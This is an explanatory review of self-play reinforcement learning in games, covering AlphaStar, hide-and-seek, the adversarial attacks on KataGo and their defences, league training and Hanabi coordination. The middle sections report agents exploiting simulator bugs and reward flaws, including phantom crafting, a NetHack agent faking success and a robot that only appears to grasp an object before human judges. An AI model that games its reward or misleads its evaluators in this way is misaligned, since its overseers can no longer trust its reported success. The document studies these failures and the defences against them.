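Training from scratch also caused a problem for Rerun, which played worse when it could buy Divine Rapier from the beginning. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that a hero drops on dying, so the enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five had coped with the item, perhaps because it didn't encounter Divine Rapier until late in training, when teammates already shared their rewards equally. The order in which an agent encounters the parts of a game can affect what it learns, even without human data.

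### Capture the Flag in Quake III

Agents can also develop recognizable teamwork without demonstrations. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents that learned Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home. The agents received only the screen image and the game's points.

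A population of agents trained together, and each learned its own internal reward to supplement the rare reward for winning. They learned to navigate the map, follow others and defend. They won more often than strong human players, whether as teammates or as opponents.

Jaderberg calls these behaviours humanlike. No one had shown the agents these behaviours, so the structure of the game probably favours such play. For example, a defended flag is harder to take, whether a human or an agent is defending it. Because agents can come to play like humans without imitating them, humanlike play does not show that replays shaped a policy.

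### Why these games were learnable

AlphaStar's version without human data faced a game with far more possible actions, received no reward until the game ended and practised for a limited time. The table compares it with the agents that succeeded. The practice figure for Dota 2 is for Rerun and is calculated from its training settings.

| | Possible actions at each step | Reward during the game | Practice |
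|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar without human data | About 10²⁶ | None | 10 billion steps |
| Generals.io, 2026 | At most 4,761 | None | About 40 billion turns |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 on average | Frequent | Over a trillion steps |

More practice helps, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In a smaller experiment, Straka and colleagues trained five Generals.io agents from random weights for a day each, on a single GPU and a smaller board. Each agent made about 2.3 billion decisions, less than a quarter of the steps in the AlphaStar test. All five ended about 750 Elo points above runs that were still stuck at an early stage. An agent can therefore learn the basics of Generals.io with less practice than AlphaStar's failed version had.

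Chance also affects how long this takes. In another group of five runs, identical except for their random numbers, two stayed at that early stage for about 16 and 20 hours before they improved. The other three were far ahead by then. AlphaStar's version without human data might likewise have been on a temporary plateau.

Frequent rewards speed up learning, but they aren't always essential. Straka and colleagues tested an extra reward for land and army on four pairs of Generals.io runs. The runs with the extra reward led by an average of about 150 Elo points after a day and about 90 after two days. Berner and colleagues trained a small Dota 2 agent that was rewarded only for the game's outcome. It learned much more slowly and played the early game less well, but it consistently beat a scripted opponent that could defeat beginners. The lack of rewards during the game therefore can't by itself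 explain AlphaStar's result.

The number of actions matters most when an agent has to combine them correctly before it gets a useful result. In Generals.io, a move consists only of a cell, a direction and whether to move half the units or nearly all of them. When the bases are a few steps apart, even random moves sometimes capture a general.

Dota 2 offers more actions, but scripts handled OpenAI Five's purchases, and the game can progress even when the heroes play badly. In one match against OG, OpenAI Five's heroes abandoned an attack on a tower, and their creeps destroyed it half a minute later. A StarCraft agent has to manage every step itself, from gathering resources to attacking.

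AlphaStar therefore most likely failed because a random player almost never won through its own actions, and nothing in its early training made winning easier. No experiment has tested this in StarCraft II by adding easier starting positions and changing nothing else.

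## When do agents exploit bugs in the game instead of playing it?

An agent that starts from random play learns the game as the program runs it, including its bugs. The best-known example is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play, without human examples, to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The agents built shelters and used ramps much as people might, but they also learned to ride boxes across the floor, which real physics would not allow.

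### Six stages of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move around, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects.

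After this head start, the hiders earn +1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers earn the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points if they go too far outside an 18-metre square. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

New strategies appeared in six stages, mostly as answers to what the other team had just learned.

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
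| Start of training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes to reach the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

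Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But seekers could still climb locked ramps. They learned to drag a box next to one, use the ramp to climb onto the box, ride it to the shelter and jump in. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding it can move the box too.

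After the hiders began locking ramps, the seekers took about 270 million games to discover surfing. The delay makes sense because surfing, like the StarCraft plans discussed earlier, helps only once the agent has completed the whole series of actions.

### Other bugs, and what stopped them

Dharna and colleagues describe two more exploits by hiders. In early versions, the play area had no boundary, so hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists a fourth, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves into the air.

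| Exploit | Who gained | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Running away for ever | Hiders | The designers added walls and a penalty for leaving |
| Pushing ramps through the wall | Hiders | No fix reported |
| Launching from a ramp | Seekers | No fix reported |
| Surfing on boxes | Seekers | Hiders learned to lock the boxes |

Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win by running away, while Packt Hub reports that hiders learned to do this only in rare cases. Both may be true if few hiders learned to run away but those that did always won.

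An opponent can sometimes limit a bug that the designers leave in place. The hiders learned to counter box surfing by locking every box, but their average reward kept falling afterwards, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider did. The seekers had no counter to running away, because the hiders could get far ahead before the seekers were able to move.

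Fixing one flaw may leave others for agents to find. Dharna and colleagues report two exploits from small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controlled each unit. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Protoss shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again, without finishing off the enemy. In experiments without these intermediate rewards, the agents walked out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought fairly well, and the agents' reward went up. The designers had to change how the boundary of that area worked.

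### Why a better opponent can make a bug useful

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call this kind of back-and-forth an autocurriculum, a series of challenges that learners create for one another. They define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with others. They imagine one person placing stones on an empty Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and after that there is nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with the same goal turns the game into Go, and each player's progress gives the other something new to solve.

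The seekers' reward in hide-and-seek shows how this process can make a bug worth using. After the head start, 144 steps remain. Suppose a seeker surfs into the shelter after 60 steps and sees the hiders from then on. The seekers lose 60 points and gain 84, for a total of +24. The bug is there from the start of training, but hiders run around in the open early on. Ordinary chasing might then keep one in view for 100 steps and earn +56, so surfing would earn less. Once the hiders have a sealed shelter and have locked the ramps away, chasing earns −144, so surfing is 168 points better.

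An adapting opponent therefore pushes an agent towards any remaining advantage, whether or not the designers intended it. In a variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders tried to stop them. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used their head start to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This surprised the designers as much as surfing had, although it needed no bug.

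Competition doesn't guarantee that agents will find a given bug. An autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies, as self-play may in rock-paper-scissors. The hide-and-seek agents also needed a world that was varied enough. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, teams of one to three agents reached only the fourth stage, and teams of one reached only the second. In those simpler games, lone hiders carried boxes as shields while they ran, and no agents learned to surf.

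### Exploits without self-play

Agents also exploit bugs and badly designed rewards when they have no learning opponent. Dharna and colleagues give 26 examples of surprising behaviour, 16 of them new accounts from the researchers involved. The collection follows one by Joel Lehman and others (2020) that focused on evolutionary search, the method that produced the Brood War agents.

In one case, researchers rewarded a single agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's own score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. This is a reward exploit, because the game worked as programmed but its score was a poor measure of what the researchers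 wanted.

Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary method to train an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, and even extinguished fireballs as they began to form. These movements exploited the network's incorrect predictions in unusual situations, so they would fail in the real Doom.

Evolutionary search can find such shortcuts in physical equipment too. Bird and Layzell used it to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They removed the capacitors, which normally set the timing in such a circuit, to force an unusual solution. One design got a near-perfect score without generating a steady signal. It had turned the circuit board into a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which looked stable during the two-thousandths of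 a second that the test measured.

Two different search methods have also found similar tricks for walking robots. The collection by Lehman and others describes a simulated six-legged robot that flipped onto its back to move without its feet touching the ground. Years later, Batra and colleagues searched for varied ways to make a simulated humanoid move, and removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell. The humanoid dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips.

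Exploits can therefore arise without self-play. All of these systems searched widely for whatever raised a score, and the score or the simulator allowed something the designers hadn't considered. When OpenAI announced the hide-and-seek results, it wrote that agents "quite often" exploit their environment in unintended ways.

We can't determine from these collections whether self-play makes exploits more common, because their editors chose cases that were surprising. A proper test would train some agents against copies of themselves and others against a fixed opponent, all in the same flawed simulator. Baker and colleagues did train agents in the hide-and-seek world without competition, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Those agents moved objects around with no obvious purpose. But they had no reason to get into a shelter, so we can't infer much from their behaviour about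 whether training against a fixed opponent would have led them to surf.

### Do human demonstrations prevent exploits?

An agent that starts from human play might avoid bugs that people don't use. DeepMind's developers suggested a similar explanation for why AlphaStar left some interface abilities unused, but they didn't test it. There are few controlled comparisons, and no one appears to have repeated the hide-and-seek experiment with agents that first imitated people.

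The closest comparison comes from Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and craft them into tools. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. The videos did not show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers trained a second network on a smaller set of recordings that included the keys, and used it to guess the actions in the online videos. The agent then learned to imitate those actions.

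Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agents earned rewards for obtaining each item needed, from logs to diamonds. They played alone, so this was not self-play. Most of the agents that started from human play also had a KL penalty.

| Starting point | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
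| Imitation of all the videos | Reward of about 13; mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| The same, then further imitation of early-game videos | Reward of about 25; made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Both stages of imitation, but no KL penalty | Stopped improving at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Human data helped the agents play Minecraft, but it did not reliably prevent them from exploiting a bug. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent trained on all the videos learned "phantom crafting". If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player can't use the item, but the reward system counted it, so the agent collected rewards for phantom items and failed to learn to make real ones. The agent with further training on early-game videos did not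 do this.

The researchers suggest that the early-game videos taught the second agent to craft basic items properly, and that it could then use those items to earn larger rewards that phantom crafting did not lead to. This suggests that demonstrations can help an agent avoid an exploit if they make the intended way of playing easy enough to find. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the extra videos changed much more than the agent's use of this bug.

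The two accounts of the first agent also conflict. Dharna and colleagues report that it failed to learn even the steps needed for a basic pickaxe. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that it mined iron ore, which requires a real stone pickaxe, and attributes the agent's later failure to how rarely the imitation policy smelted iron. Phantom crafting may have been a problem only in some training runs, or may have slowed the agent without stopping it.

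The agent that exploited the bug had learned from people. The agent with random weights had no human data and earned almost no reward, so it can hardly have been competent enough to make much use of the bug. We can't conclude that a competent agent trained without demonstrations would have avoided phantom crafting, since the researchers had no such agent.

A KL penalty may also do little against a bug that requires only ordinary actions, because the penalty depends on how unusual the actions are. Minecraft players often click on recipes and close their inventories, so the penalty for phantom crafting might be small.

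Human knowledge can help an agent find a bug that weaker agents miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for NetHack, a dungeon game, that earned rewards based partly on what a language model rated as progress. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It appeared to succeed in 40 per cent of its games, far more than earlier agents, but it had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed appearance at random, and the program recorded a success when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had helped the agent explore well enough to discover this. They had not given it demonstrations, so the case shows only that human knowledge in the reward doesn't rule out exploits.

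Asking people to judge the results has a similar limitation. In a robotics experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched video clips and chose the ones in which a simulated robot seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

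Human demonstrations can also contain exploits. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, often use glitches to skip large parts of a game. An agent that imitated their recordings would learn the glitches as normal play, and a KL penalty towards those recordings could discourage it from giving them up. Developers could leave such recordings out, but only if they recognized the glitches.

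Human demonstrations without exploits may not stop an agent from learning one if the reward stays the same. An agent that imitated people finishing the CoastRunners course would start out racing. If reinforcement learning then rewarded only the score, and the agent circled the lagoon often enough to learn how many points that earned, it would have a strong incentive to stop racing. A strong enough penalty for departing from human play could prevent this, but it might also prevent the agent from finding a better way to race.

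## Why do strong self-play agents lose to strange tactics?

An agent trained by self-play can have serious weaknesses even when the game program has no bugs. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person, lost nearly all its games to an attacker that beginners can beat. Self-play can leave such weaknesses because the agent forgets how to beat old strategies while it learns to beat new ones, or because the copies it plays against never create the situations in which it would make mistakes.

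### Cycling

A rock-paper-scissors agent that learns only to beat its latest copy cycles through the same three strategies. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock again. Each version beats the previous one every time, which looks like steady progress, but all of them have an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

The agent does better if it learns to beat the average of all its past versions, a method called fictitious self-play. Suppose it starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and switches gesture whenever two answers are equally good. Its first six choices are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors. An opponent who faces a random pick from those six can gain at most 1/6 per round on average, and this figure shrinks towards zero as the history grows. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy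 approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Strategies are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock, paper and scissors are non-transitive because they beat each other in a cycle. A rating scale such as Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent this cycle.

Most games combine the two patterns. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares a game to a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents general strength, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is widest in the middle, where players know enough to have many distinct plans but not enough to answer all of them. It narrows near the upper end, because few strategies are that good and the better one usually wins. An agent that practises against only one opponent may cycle through mid-level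 strategies without getting stronger. A large enough population of varied opponents forces it to improve, since it can't beat them all by switching from one plan to another.

Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in nine games. Human play can show it too. *JiangJun* (2023) examined over 10,000 xiangqi (Chinese chess) games from an online platform and found the most cycling among players with middling ratings.

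If Go has this shape, an agent far above human level should be near the narrow end and almost never lose to a weak player.

### Attacks on simulated robots

An early sign of this problem came from *Adversarial Policies* (2019), in which Adam Gleave and colleagues studied games where two simulated humanoid robots wrestled in a round arena or one took a penalty kick against the other. The robots had learned by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues then trained attackers against these robots, which were no longer learning, and some attackers won while barely acting.

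These robots had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, and this variety did not protect them. But they also weren't very good. A humanoid that can hardly keep its balance may fall over after a small change in its movements, and stronger agents might not have this problem.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. The attacker used a similar training method with three main changes:

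- It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It faced early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, then the latest version with more and more search.

The attacker started from random weights. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the weights.

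The first attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. The attacker took one corner and left a few scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo treated those stones as dead and passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, the scattered stones prevented the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo. On average, KataGo predicted a 134-point win when it was one move from losing by 86. When the attacker also simulated KataGo's search, it won 88 per cent of games against KataGo with eight steps of search per move, but only 8 per cent with sixteen.

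Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and trained a new attacker. It learned a different tactic:

1. The attacker makes a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly encloses the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

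KataGo could normally save the ring by capturing the small group inside. In one game it had more than 100 moves to respond, and even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a way to save the ring until the last of those moves. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before it lost the ring.

The table shows how often this attacker won against KataGo without the passing rule. A "visit" is one step of search, in which the program examines one more position.

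| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used 600 visits and a much smaller network, and was trained with 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

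The attacker beats KataGo despite being bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. This creates a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. The cycle spans almost the full range of skill, and the spinning-top account predicts very few cycles like that. The account may still describe most pairs of strategies, since an attacker like this is hard to find among all the weak ways to play. But we can't infer from a program's superhuman strength that it will beat every weak player.

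### Transfer to other programs and people

The ring tactic is an opponent-specific exploit by the definitions used so far, but it works against a family of opponents. Without further training, the attacker beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

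A Go expert on the team learned the tactic from the attacker's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the KGS server, which was based on KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat anyone. Other people have since used the tactic against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

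Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, winning 90 per cent of games when it used no search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits.

### Why rings confuse the network

A group's "liberties" are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the network may not detect that the information has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as safe.

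Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one or two stones, without changing the best move or which groups were alive. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. This is evidence that the ring shape triggers the error, but it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

Self-play would rarely correct such an error. Rings hardly ever arise in normal play, and a player has to give up a lot of the board to set one up. If both copies evaluate the ring as safe, neither will normally set one up. KataGo loses because it misjudges positions that its training seldom contained. This differs from the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors, because Go has no hidden information and a perfect player could always win from a winning position without being unpredictable.

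More search helps somewhat. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But attackers trained against more search learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started about one in 1,250 of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

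*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they used self-play to train a new program from scratch, with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network gradually combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

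| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings until December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings until December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings until May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
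| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones. It expected to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though its network received an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

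The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But the nine rounds also seem to have made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The version from before the rounds beat the hardened one in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The hardened program learned to beat each attacker it met, usually more than 95 per cent of the time, but small changes to the ring could beat it again. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, and an amateur can defend against all these attacks almost every time. The program therefore apparently learned to handle particular rings rather than learning the general principle.

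The vision transformer result suggests that convolution isn't the cause. Even the original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. They can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning, since all the programs they tested had learned by self-play.

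In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so methods that need less compute might help defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent performs badly, without training an attacker. It works with any agent design, but finding a failure doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the general lesson from it.

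### Would human games have closed the gap?

The attacks on Go programs don't show whether a program that learned from people would handle rings as easily as amateurs do. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. FineArt and Golaxy, which also lost to the ring tactic, are closed-source. Tseng and colleagues think they probably have a similar design, but even if they do, they may have been trained partly on human games.

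The nearest evidence on the effect of human games comes from two projects that Tseng and colleagues mention, which trained Go networks to imitate games by people and by other programs. One of these networks, ResTNet, combines convolution with a transformer. It resisted a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. This result doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because the improvement could come from the network's design and Tseng and colleagues do not say how much of its training data came from people.

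Human games might not have been enough. Wang and colleagues call rings "very uncommon in normal play". They give no count for human games, but good players have little reason to build rings that their opponents can easily save. KataGo practised from hand-picked rings in one game out of 1,250, and later in several times as many, but still lost to new variations. An ordinary collection of human games probably contains fewer useful examples than that.

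Replays also record people's moves but not the reasoning behind them. A player who counts liberties can count them for a group of any shape. A network that imitates the player is trained only on the resulting moves, mostly on groups that aren't rings, so it could learn the same faulty shortcut as KataGo.

Human games might help indirectly, by preserving cautious habits. An early version of KataGo resisted one of the attacker's intermediate tactics better than later versions did. It seems to have survived because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save a large group. An agent that imitated weak players could get the same accidental protection, but it would lose it as it learned to stop making unnecessary moves.

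Once people knew what to look for, players on the internet found other arrangements of rings, and Wu improved KataGo's defence by adding them to the training positions. But many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses before. Records of people playing against KataGo would therefore not have revealed the problem either.

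Researchers could measure the effect of human data by training two copies of KataGo, one starting from random weights and the other from weights learned from human games. They would give attackers the same amount of compute against each. If the copy that started from human games were harder to beat, they would still need to check whether it had learned to judge rings of stones or just avoided making them.

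### League training

AlphaStar's developers expected both cycling and undiscovered weaknesses, so they trained a league of agents with different roles and regularly saved frozen copies of them as future opponents. The league had three main agents (one for each StarCraft race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters.

A main agent played 35 per cent of its games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players, chosen by difficulty. The remaining 15 per cent were against past main agents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters. If x is the agent's chance of beating a past player, the chance of selecting that player was proportional to

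(1 − x)ᵖ,

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 95 per cent of the time and always loses to one exploiter. If it chose opponents equally, it would meet the exploiter in 1 per cent of its games and could almost ignore it. With p = 2, it meets the exploiter in about 80 per cent of them.

When a main exploiter won less than a fifth of its games against the current main agents, it played half its games against older versions of them. It met opponents of about its own level most often, because selection was proportional to x(1 − x), where x is its chance of winning. League exploiters played past members of the whole league, facing harder opponents more often.

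Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents, using main agents only. The last column gives an agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
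| Half current, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained only against their current version reached a high rating, just 21 points below the best. But on average, such an agent lost more often than it won against at least one of its past versions, as would happen if it were cycling. A rating based on varied test opponents hardly shows this. Training only against past versions largely prevented forgetting but slowed learning, perhaps because many games were against opponents the agent had long surpassed.

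Adding exploiters raised the main agents' ratings further, as the earlier ablation showed, and made the whole population harder to exploit. The league's score against the other leagues rose from 6 per cent with main agents alone to 35 per cent with main exploiters added and 62 per cent with both kinds of exploiter.

The full league contained about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Main agents saved a copy every two billion steps, so they make up about a third of the league's nearly 900 players. As a result, roughly thirty times as many trios include an exploiter as don't, which explains part of the difference. After adjusting for this, cycles are still about 500 times as common in trios with an exploiter. Exploiters learned specialist plans that beat some strong agents and lost to others, while newer main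 agents mostly beat older ones.

Both Go teams suggest that training with a population of agents, as in a league, could help protect KataGo, but neither tested it. The nine rounds of attack and defence resembled a small league with one main agent and one main exploiter, but each new attacker started from the previous one, and they all attacked rings. A league with more exploiters, restarted regularly, might have found a wider range of weaknesses.

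AlphaStar's results against people don't show how well its league protected it from exploits. The final agents played only 30 games per race on the public ranking, under anonymous accounts, against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. They stopped an earlier round of testing after AlphaStar lost its anonymity. A player who had faced the same agent fifty times, or studied its games as the Go expert studied the attacker's, might have found a reliable way to win.

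The search for weaknesses in AlphaStar's league was also biased towards human play, because its exploiters started as policies trained to imitate people. The attacker trained against KataGo started from random weights and found a tactic that people had apparently never used against it. AlphaStar's exploiters may have missed similar weaknesses that no human style of play would expose.

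## Why do self-play agents fail to cooperate with people?

An agent that has never seen a human game can beat people in competitive games, but in cooperative games it may play almost perfectly with its own copies and badly with everyone else. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a fair two-player zero-sum game doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, but an equilibrium strategy in a cooperative game works only with a partner who follows the matching one.

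Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that even unlimited computing power would not enable self-play agents to cooperate with people, because there may be many ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that learned to talk to each other from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

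### Two drivers on a narrow road

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and score 1. Otherwise, they score 0.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

If the partner keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p. Two copies in self-play start with p near 0.5. If chance moves p to 0.51, keeping left earns 0.02 more, so training makes both copies keep left more often. This widens the gap until both always keep left. In another training run, chance may move p below 0.5 instead, and both copies then learn to keep right.

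Each run produces a pair that scores 1. But if half the runs settle on each side, two agents from different runs match only half the time, so they average one half, the same as if they chose sides at random. More training doesn't help, because nothing in the reward favours the side that people use. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a driving agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive on the wrong side of the road.

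A mismatch here hurts both drivers, whereas a surprise in StarCraft hurts only the opponent. Mismatches also become more likely as the number of arbitrary choices grows. Two separately trained agents that must agree on ten choices like this one succeed in about one of every 1,024 pairings.

### Coded hints in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to lay out cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a shared token to show the partner all of their cards of one colour or one rank. If the players make three wrong plays, the game ends and they normally score zero.

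Agents can easily turn hints into private conventions. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. The ten possible hints are enough for a separate instruction to play or discard each of the five cards, although a player can give only hints that match a card in the partner's hand. Such a code is efficient, but ten instructions can be assigned to ten hints in about 3.6 million ways, so two training runs are unlikely to choose the same one.

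In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with the same self-play method, varying only the network's design and the random numbers. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

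### Remedies that use no human data

Other-Play is a change to self-play that prevents some of these codes. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, since swapping their names changes nothing about the game. During training, Hu and colleagues therefore shuffled the colours separately for each agent, so that one agent's blue might be the other's red. A code that gives blue a special meaning then fails even in training. Formally, the agent maximizes

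average over φ of J(π, φ(π)),

where J is the team's expected score, π is the agent's policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged.

In a game with ten levers, two players each choose a lever without talking and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Each of the first nine levers gives a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine and would never choose the tenth. The resulting agent earns 1 with a copy of itself but only about 0.11 on average with an agent from another training run. Other-Play treats the nine as indistinguishable, so its agent chooses the tenth and earns 0.9 with any agent trained the same way.

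In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average score of separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the network to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard raised the score to 17.65 without Other-Play, and using both raised it to 22.07. Other-Play does not remove every code. One agent trained with it used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play's shuffling of colours doesn't disrupt this code because the hint means the same thing whichever colour it names.

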